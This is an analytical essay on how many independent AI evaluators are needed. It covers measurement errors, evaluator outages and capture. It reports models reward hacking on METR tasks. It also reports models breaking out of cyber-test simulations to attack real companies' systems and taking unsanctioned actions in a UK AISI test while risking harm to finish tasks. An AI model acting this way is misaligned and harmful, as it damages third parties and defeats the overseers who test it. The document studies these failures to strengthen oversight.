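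On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its formula contained a penalty that made every curve flatter than the data warranted. This tended to shorten the estimated horizons of weak models, and it lengthened those of strong ones. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Everyone who had copied the old figures had copied the mistake, so comparing the copies would not have revealed it.

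A 20% error is small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR's corrected estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, but it fell to just over 7 hours when METR left out the few tasks that are public. In another check, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the change improved the model's results, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks.

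The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, about one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR thinks it probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Most of the other reasonable changes it tried also lowered its recent horizon estimates. A second organisation that ran the same tasks with the same assumed lengths would err in the same direction.

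The choice of tasks had a large effect even when METR did all the work itself. When it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, its time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of these changes came from the new tasks and random variation, and few from the move to Inspect, a different system for running the tasks. For an independent check, a second set of tasks therefore looks more useful than a second system for running the same ones.

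METR detected more reward hacking, which it calls cheating, by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The rule for scoring runs with reward hacking mattered far more for Sol than in the invented hospital test.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
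| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Each way of counting cheating is defensible. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may still be able to, and the ability to find and exploit a fault in the test may itself be a dangerous capability. If several evaluators had adopted METR's standard method for consistency, they might all have reported about 11 hours, and readers wouldn't have known that another defensible rule gives a result more than 20 times as high.

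After its measurement failed, METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well be correct, but this evidence was less independent than the measurement would have been, because the scores came from the company whose model METR was checking and METR's own series is one of the main records of the trend.

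### What openness can correct

The same case shows that having one prominent measure helps because many people look at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and data, and lists changes by date, including the March correction. It also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If ten evaluators each had a private measure, a misplaced penalty in one of them might go unnoticed. METR also published all three figures for Sol when it could have given only the standard one. METR (2026) includes a note by one of the measure's main authors, who thinks many people overstate its precision.

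Public data also lets outsiders disagree in detail. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the outside reanalysis, fitted a different statistical model, which lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It concluded that METR's horizons for 80% success, a stricter version of the measure, were too long by roughly a factor of ten. People who work on METR's analysis replied, including one who had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He or she suggested that the critic's result was so low partly because some task lengths were only estimates. The critic withdrew one claim about METR's method. The two sides did not settle the disagreement, but readers can now see that the 80% figure depends heavily on how the data is analyzed.

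This kind of scrutiny has limits. In its account of the March mistake, METR doesn't say who found it, so the account is not evidence that outside readers catch such errors. The critic had only the average human time for each task, not the individual times, and most of the tasks are private. Reanalysis can correct how METR calculates a horizon from scores, but it can't show what models would have scored on other tasks.

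Testing some objections therefore requires new data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic, and says the human times came from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR has openly acknowledged the first problem. To measure how much either problem matters, someone would have to write different tasks and time different people on them. The results would be most informative if they did not start from METR's material.

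### Choosing evaluators for their differences

Spreading evaluation among more organisations does little good if they all run the same tests with the same software and the same idea of the threat. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, six evaluators are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, so two evaluators with unrelated errors do better than those six. A small group can be more diverse than a large market, especially if newcomers to the market save money by adopting whatever the established evaluators use.

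A different test still has to be a good one, and results from different tests are harder to compare. Evaluators can reduce this problem by all running a few of the same tasks and writing the rest themselves.

Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware engineers, who don't leave the differences between backup systems to chance. They look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. AI evaluators could publish which task sets, software, grading models and threat models they use, and funders could look for any that all the evaluators share.

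An evaluator that concentrates on what the others are likely to miss can add even more than an independent one, because its errors may be negatively correlated with theirs. Three evaluators whose errors have a correlation of −0.2 would be as informative as five independent ones. A government with money for one more cyber evaluator would therefore probably learn more from a capable team that studies everyone else's methods for gaps and writes its own attacks than from several more teams running Cybench.

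## What happens when an evaluator that many rely on fails?

A second team that writes its own tests is also useful when the first team can't work. An evaluator can lose control of a test, stop work for weeks or close permanently. The more developers depend on it, the more testing stops. In the summer of 2026, developers learned that a fault at Irregular, a cyber testing company, had affected four of them.

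### One fault, four developers

Irregular is small for an evaluator in its position. The Indian Express reported that it was founded in 2023, has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, testing before a release usually involves running thousands of simulated attacks on the new model and at least one other for comparison, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. Because the models run without their usual safeguards against hacking, systems outside the simulation are safe only if the models cannot reach them.

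In some of Irregular's simulations, the models were told they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. In one scenario, Irregular's engineers also invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they attacked real systems.

An unrelated failure led to the discovery. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began to review its own cyber tests on 23 July and stopped all of them the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs, in which Claude models had left Irregular's simulation and gained access to the real systems of three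 organisations. Anthropic told Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The other developers learned of the fault from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) heard from Irregular on 29 July and disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website. Meta confirmed a case the same week, according to Martin's (2026) *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google confirmed its own case only on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

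Google thought it did not need to announce the incident. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the company said Gemini had stopped before doing further damage and its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular, the evaluator, said the cause was the same as in the other cases and that it had told every affected developer in late July. The public therefore learned about one fault in four stages over seven weeks, although Irregular had known almost from the start which clients it affected.

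### Where the accounts differ

In its postmortem, which The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates to 14 August, Irregular attributes all the incidents to "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Both companies could be right about the cause if one network setting governed several scenarios, but they can't both be right about how many scenarios the fault affected. A client who believed Irregular would discard only one test's results.

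*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) also gives different dates, placing the incidents in May, while Anthropic's July account put its earliest cases in April. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in another test by the same partner. It had missed this incident in July because its search left out a set of transcripts, an omission it noticed in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe, according to results released on 9 September (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). If the January case had the same cause as the others, the fault went unnoticed for about six months.

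It is also unclear whether someone chose the wrong setting or Irregular and its clients had different ideas of what the right setting was. OpenAI said that Irregular had intended the tests to be isolated. Anthropic described both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular called the access unintentional, but argued that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. It promised to agree each test's set-up more clearly with its clients. Checking the machines would catch a wrong setting, but catching a misunderstanding also requires the two sides to compare what they expect.

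Nobody has published a total, and adding up the developers' figures would not give one, because several of their models attacked the same website. Irregular put the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first count of six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Even rates this low can make a breach likely when an evaluator runs many simulations. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000 and testing a model takes 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one breach is 22% for one model and 92% over ten models.

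Security specialists criticised the postmortem. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. He also said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and set no criteria for checking them. The article also criticised Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the affected third parties. This seems unfair, because Irregular's post says it made sure they were notified.

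A more serious problem emerged later. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment for another five weeks. A week before the postmortem, Irregular had also declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected any other clients. It may have owed its clients confidentiality, which would be normal in such contracts. If so, the only company that knew how far the fault had spread could not disclose this, and every outsider who relied on Irregular's tests had to wait for its clients to speak.

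An opinion column, SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, proposes that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", so that an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration three months after a test can tell the client whether its runs used that configuration. Receipts would be most valuable for a widely used evaluator, because one search of its records could identify every affected client.

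### What stopped

Anthropic halted tests by outsiders for several weeks and its own tests for less time. By 31 August, at most 39 days after the halt began, it had resumed external cyber testing, Reuters reported. It had also paused some higher-risk training environments, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that not all of that training had restarted.

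The pause covered external cyber tests of unreleased models, not just Irregular's. Evaluators that had done nothing wrong therefore lost work too, and a spare evaluator would not have kept external testing going. The pause was reasonable, since Anthropic had discovered that it relied on a single layer of defence, and it couldn't assume that other evaluators' simulations were better sealed. But having several evaluators protects against the failure of one only if developers can quickly tell that the others don't have the same fault.

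Irregular's response also affected its clients more widely. It disabled the faulty test and, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), cut off internet access for every model it tested until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular says some attack scenarios are less realistic without the internet. A model tested under this restriction may look weaker than it is, so even clients whose models never left the simulation may have received less informative results.

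Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out conditions for any organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the tests must run without internet access. Evaluators must check the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the runs in real time so that they can stop any that go out of bounds. These precautions seem sensible however many evaluators there are, but they will also raise the cost of entering the field.

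This fault was discovered because models left traces on real systems. If it had made the models worse at attacking, for example by cutting off their tools late in long runs, outside organisations would have had nothing to notice. The incidents are good evidence that one evaluator's fault can affect several developers, but they don't show how often evaluators make these less visible mistakes.

### Would more testers have done better?

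The same events also support having few evaluators. Only one fault needed repair, and Irregular warned OpenAI two days after Anthropic had warned Irregular. If the four developers had used four evaluators, each with its own badly sealed simulation, somebody would have had to find four faults, and Anthropic's discovery would not have led directly to the others. Constantin similarly distinguishes a misconfiguration at one supplier, which is a problem of supplier management, from four companies separately losing control of their models, which would reveal something about what models can do.

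UK AISI also had an incident in the same weeks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at simulated network attacks. In 10 of them, from 25 to 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

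Here the internet connection was intentional. UK AISI wanted the models to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. It had accepted the risk with earlier models but did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the models how they could use the connection, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the permitted limits. Although UK AISI was independent of Irregular, it made further mistakes of its own.

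UK AISI did better at noticing the incident. Its security team saw unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of the actions, and contained the incident within about an hour. The team used general security monitoring not designed to watch the test, but a small evaluator might not have had a security team. UK AISI also published the number of runs, the models involved and its own errors within about a week. Some applicants could not detect or contain a failure, which is therefore one good reason to limit the number of evaluators, but a minimum standard could exclude those applicants without fixing a number.

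The two incidents also had a model in common, Mythos 5, which was responsible for most of UK AISI's cases and one of Anthropic's. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September, after concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all of its incidents. But evaluators with entirely separate software could still have accidents at the same time if they all test a model that tends to take such risks.

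After both incidents, the organisations involved turned to METR. Anthropic signed an agreement for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. It gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and access to employees, who may share confidential information. UK AISI said it was working out the scope of a similar review. If a single body had done all the evaluation, there would have been no other evaluator to investigate it. But for now both organisations are relying on the same nonprofit, whose own tests may one day need investigating too.

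### When the organisation disappears

Unlike Irregular, which kept working after its incidents, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did not survive its crisis. Until 2002 it was one of five firms that audited most of the world's large companies. Its clients included Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002 with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

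Clients had begun to leave Andersen well before the verdict, since an auditor's signature is of little use once investors distrust it. Most of the large ones went to the remaining four firms, as did many of Andersen's partners and staff. Much of its expertise survived, but large multinationals now had four firms to choose from instead of five. Companies that already used one of the four for other work that conflicted with auditing had even fewer options.

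Regulators and prosecutors then had to consider what would happen if another large auditor collapsed. In 2005, KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted to helping clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. It agreed to pay $456 million, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution. Many commentators thought the government had held back because prosecuting KPMG could have left only three large auditors. If an AI evaluator became equally hard to replace, the governments that relied on it would have a similar reason to treat its failures leniently.

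Official studies have not agreed on how having fewer large audit firms affected audits. *Public Accounting Firms*, a 2003 study by Congress's investigative agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the four largest firms audited 78% of American public companies, which accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales. It found no evidence that competition had suffered so far, and could not link consolidation to the price or quality of audits. When GAO returned to the subject in 2008, fees had risen, but most of those it consulted attributed this mainly to stricter accounting and audit rules after Enron. More than 80% of the large companies it surveyed said they had at most three auditors to choose from. GAO saw no compelling need for immediate action.

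British authorities were more worried. In 2013 the Competition Commission concluded that large companies were probably paying more, for lower quality and less innovation, than they would in a market that worked well. But it put much of the blame on companies' reluctance to switch auditors and on auditors who focused more on managers than on shareholders. A fifth firm would not necessarily solve those problems. Its successor, the Competition and Markets Authority, reported in 2019 that the four firms audited 97% of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. It recommended that most of these companies appoint two joint auditors, at least one from outside the four, so that smaller firms could gain the experience to take on large clients.

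These studies suggest that losing Andersen left companies with fewer auditors to choose from, and that no new large firm replaced it. They don't show that audits got worse. AI evaluation could be more fragile in two ways. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large audit firms from five to four, but because AI evaluators specialise, losing one could leave a field with no established evaluator. The law also required public companies to be audited, so Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor, whereas AI developers could usually go without an outside evaluation.

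If an evaluator closed, its old results would also be hard to check. Had Irregular shut in August, its clients would have had to work out which past tests were faulty without help from the staff who built them. Other evaluators might have hired those staff, but to repeat the tests they would also have needed the simulated networks and the records of how Irregular had configured them.

### What a spare is worth

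Suppose a single evaluator is unavailable 10% of the time because of an accident, an investigation or a dispute with a developer. If a second evaluator is also unavailable 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are unavailable only 1% of the time. If half of each evaluator's outages have a shared cause, that cause alone makes both unavailable 5% of the time. The table applies these figures to ten major releases a year, spread evenly.

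| Evaluators able to do the test | Share of the time with none available | Days a year | Releases affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 37 | One a year |
| Two, unrelated outages | 1% | 4 | One in ten years |
| Two, half of outages shared | 5% | 19 | One in about two years |
| Three, half of outages shared | 5% | 18 | One in about two years |

When half the causes of failure are shared, adding a second evaluator still halves the time without any test, but adding a third barely reduces it further. Money for a third would be better spent on removing a shared cause, such as a common cloud provider or a developer's practice of pausing all evaluators at once. The events of July 2026 look more like the lower rows of the table than the second row. UK AISI stopped its related tests on 28 July, while Anthropic's halt was in force and just before Irregular told OpenAI about its fault.

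In the earlier example, an evaluator had fixed costs of $6 million a year. For that amount, an independent spare would cover 0.9 releases a year that would otherwise have no evaluator, at about $6.7 million each. If half the causes of failure were shared, it would cover about 0.47, at nearly $13 million each. The benefit depends on whether a developer must wait for a test. If it must, the spare saves it a delay. If it may release the model anyway, as it usually can now, the spare prevents a release without an outside test, which is worth much more to everyone else.

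All this assumes that the spare can take over immediately. An evaluator that needs two months to negotiate access and prepare its tests could not have helped during the 39-day halt, though it could replace an evaluator that had closed for good. To cover short outages, a spare needs signed agreements, working accounts, tasks that its staff have already tried, and free time. If two evaluators are both fully booked, neither can take over the other's work, so half the work stops when one of them does.

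A backup evaluator can be useful between emergencies if it runs a small share of every evaluation in its field. This would keep its staff in practice and let developers discover problems with its access to their models before they urgently needed its help. The British proposal for joint audits had a similar purpose. The drawback is that a second team would be handling unreleased models that have no safeguards all year, instead of only when the first team was unable to work.

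### When redundancy backfires

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding backups can reduce safety. More guards, which seemed an obvious improvement after the attacks of September 2001, could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: extra components can interact to cause accidents that would not otherwise happen, people may shirk because they expect others to do the job, and an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. More guards can also mean more people who might help a thief from the inside.

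Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second evaluator. Suppose one careful evaluator misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. Two equally careful and independent evaluators would both miss it 4% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and starts to miss it 45% of the time, both would miss it about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45), and the developer would be paying for two evaluations that together protect no better than one careful one.

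After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the internet connection before the tests and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Each may have assumed that the other had done so, although neither has said this. Specifying which checks each side must make, and requiring it to sign for them, would reduce that risk. With two evaluators, withholding each one's results from the other until both had reported would also help, because neither could copy a clean result or be reassured by it.

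Examples of Sagan's new accidents are easier to find. Every cyber evaluation without safeguards is a small hazard in itself, as UK AISI and Irregular both discovered. If one evaluator has a 5% chance each year of causing a serious breach outside its simulation, a second that repeats all the same work raises the chance of at least one such breach to nearly 10%. Splitting a fixed number of runs between the two would still add a second set-up that someone could get wrong. Tests that can't reach outside systems, such as a written biology quiz, don't carry this risk, so repeating them takes little more than money and staff time.

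A developer could also respond to a second evaluator by taking greater risks. It might cut its own testing, give outside evaluators less time, or release a more capable model sooner because two organisations have now examined it. Evaluators cannot prevent this by being careful, but a developer could by committing to its own testing schedule before it knows how many outside evaluators will take part.

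## Is a small circle of evaluators easier to capture?

A careful evaluator with a good backup can still mislead the public if those it examines, or those who control it, have captured it. Even without a bribe, an evaluator may soften a sentence to keep its access, a government may replace the evaluator's director, or the staff may miss a question because nobody they know would ask it. Having fewer evaluators affects each of these dangers differently.

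### What an industry gains from influence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek out regulation and usually get it run for their own benefit. Each firm can gain or lose a lot from a rule, so it has good reason to lobby. The cost to each member of the public is usually too small to be worth fighting over, or even learning about. Part of his evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway journeys were too long for trucks to take much business from the railways.

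Stigler's theory of regulatory capture fits AI only in part. A catastrophe would harm each member of the public far more than an unfair truck weight limit, but one person's letter to a legislator changes very little, so most people leave the effort to others. Most AI evaluators also lack the powers of Stigler's regulators to fix prices and keep competitors out. A developer mainly wants a reputable evaluator to report finding little danger. This limits how openly the developer can apply pressure, because the evaluator's reputation is worthless to it once readers see that the evaluator has given in.

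Keeping competitors out may still be part of the attraction. If the law required a $1 million evaluation for every model, a developer with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million would spend a tenth of its money on a single evaluation. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That request may be public-spirited, self-interested or both, and we can't tell which from Stigler's theory.

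### Four agreements with one developer

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 show how much a developer can decide when it controls access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, and to give them "employee-like access". thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations about nine weeks later: the established evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations.

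| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
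| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some of them |

These assessments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI controls them, rather than what an attacker could do with them. But METR and Apollo also test for dangerous capabilities, which requires access from the same developers.

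Direct payment is a small part of the problem. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, although OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and a place to work. thezvi thinks Goodfire looks more like a contractor, but also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. Still, a rule against fees would not stop a developer from buying an evaluator outright, and if the field had only one specialist, that purchase would leave no independent evaluator.

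OpenAI has more influence over whom the assessors meet. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem could therefore not discuss it with the assessors without the company knowing. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate Anthropic's summer incidents was more permissive on this point, since it let employees share confidential information.

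OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. Similarly, OpenAI can redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports but can't object to a finding just because it looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently.

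Transluce has editorial control of its report, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes there. That committee could act on a warning about an internal model, but a government or a customer would not learn of it from Transluce.

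METR got much less than it had asked for. In October it proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and said that experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. It also wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI offered it one training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the proposal. METR can choose what to look for within that run, but it will need OpenAI's permission to follow evidence into an earlier run or another team's model.

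### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She said interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

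OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, apparently over how they had shared information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified, thezvi expects them to discourage other employees from speaking freely. Even an assessor allowed to interview everyone would learn little from people who fear for their jobs. He also objects that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

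OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary pact that developers signed in September. The agreements may support those commitments, but the commitments fall short of what Altman had promised.

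Transluce expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, but calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. This gives both sides some support, since the programme looks like a real improvement on short pre-release tests but also like a broken promise. Nathan Calvin criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but still thought the projects reasonable as a first step.

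The developer also helped set the agenda. Two months before it announced the agreements, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies such time, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A developer's list of topics is more worrying, because if a subject is left off the list, there are no findings about it to redact.

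### How much a refusal reveals

If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal. A refusal is weaker evidence that the company has something to hide if OpenAI often refuses for ordinary reasons.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be damaging or harmless to the developer. If the developer refuses to confirm 90% of damaging claims and 30% of harmless ones, a claim it refuses to confirm has a 75% chance of being damaging. If its lawyers treat nearly everything as confidential and it also refuses to confirm 80% of harmless claims, that chance is only 53%. A developer that keeps most things secret can therefore hide bad news among routine refusals without breaking its agreement.

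An evaluator that has worked with several developers can tell when one refuses far more often than the rest, whereas a newcomer with a single client has nothing to compare. This is a modest argument for having a few evaluators that each see the whole industry. But they would also need permission to publish the comparison, and METR chose to avoid inviting comparisons between the four developers in its pilot.

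### A government's own evaluator

A public institute doesn't need developers' fees, but a government can influence it by choosing its head, setting its budget and deciding what it may publish. CAISI had trouble with all three in 2026. Its director lost his job in April, within days of starting. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has since also served as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. According to CBS News, the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September.

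In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there.

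Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown publicly that this has happened. The reports could have stopped because the centre had no permanent leader, or because its staff were busy testing unreleased models for developers who wanted confidentiality. But outsiders can't distinguish these explanations from suppression without seeing the reports, so the public has lost its evidence about both the models and CAISSI's independence. Partners still publish some of the work, such as the DualChem results that Scale AI released in October.

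The argument for keeping an evaluator close to political leaders is that even an independent one does no good if nobody listens to it. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Others told ABC News that proximity to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs the money, since its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per employee, this would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing, while Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. An underfunded institute also has to rely on developers for equipment and advice, which exposes it to the industry's influence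 as well as the government's.

Whether closeness to the White House would help depends partly on how many warnings the White House would suppress. If officials acted on 20% of the warnings from a distant CAISSI and 60% of those that a nearby CAISSI managed to issue, they would have to suppress more than two-thirds of the warnings before closeness led to less action. This calculation treats all warnings as equally important, but an administration would be most tempted to suppress those that threatened a major company or contradicted its own policy, and these may be the most important ones. A distant institute's warnings would also reach Congress and other governments even when the White House ignored them.

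Political control could distort results in the other direction too. An administration in a dispute with one developer might want a harsh report on that developer's model and a gentle one on a rival's. So even developers that the government would favour today have their own reasons to want a public evaluator it can't direct.

All this counts against having one body do everything. In the United States, a few personnel decisions left the only public evaluator of its kind without a permanent leader. American officials can't dismiss the leaders of UK AISI, which published a detailed account of its own July incident within about a week. UK AISI is an imperfect safeguard, because it depends on the same American developers for access to unreleased models. But the two institutes answer to different governments, which protects better against political control than a second institute in the same department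 would.

### People who think alike

An evaluator can refuse all outside pressure and still share the outlook of the people it examines. A shared outlook is harder to prove than a redaction, as the dispute over METR shows. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too closely tied to the leading developers. Critics have also singled out people at METR for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival.

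Some of the ties between evaluators and developers are personal. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR's chief executive once worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and several leaders of UK AISI came from major developers.

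METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that developers' former employees know best how to evaluate models. METR's funding policy addresses the suspicion that developers' money influences its work, but people can favour old colleagues, or think as they do, without being paid. The timing of the board appointment is good evidence that it didn't influence the investigation, unless the investigators expected it, but the appointment could still influence future work on OpenAI.

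People have long made similar complaints about financial regulators who come from banks, and the usual defence is that somebody has to understand the business. Waiting periods between jobs are one compromise, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include both conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. When experts are scarce, waiting periods make evaluations harder to staff. If a fifth of evaluators' staff arrived from developers each year and had to avoid their old employer's models for a year, one person in five would be unavailable for some of the work, and a team of two virologists might lose half its expertise. It would be easier to assign that work to somebody else in a larger circle.

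Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, make a harsher criticism. They argue that evaluation, as currently practised, serves the companies. A test can prevent harm, they say, only if a law stops a company from releasing a model that fails it, and such laws barely exist. They also say that testing models one at a time shifts the burden of proof, because companies may continue until somebody demonstrates a danger, when they should have to demonstrate safety first. Finally, they argue that evaluators who depend on companies for access make those companies look open, and that the evaluators' silence about extinction reassures the public.

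Defenders of the evaluators reply that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist, and that laws in Europe, California and New York have begun to put some duties on developers. They also object to guilt by association and want critics to point to specific decisions that evaluators got wrong instead. This is a fair demand, but it's hard to meet because a shared outlook mostly affects which questions people ask, and omissions are hard to identify.

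The argument about the burden of proof has little to do with the number of evaluators. Adding evaluators would not necessarily shift the burden from the public to developers, and a single institute could require developers to prove their models safe if the law gave it that power. The complaint about dependence is more relevant to the number of evaluators, and the restrictions in OpenAI's agreements give it some support.

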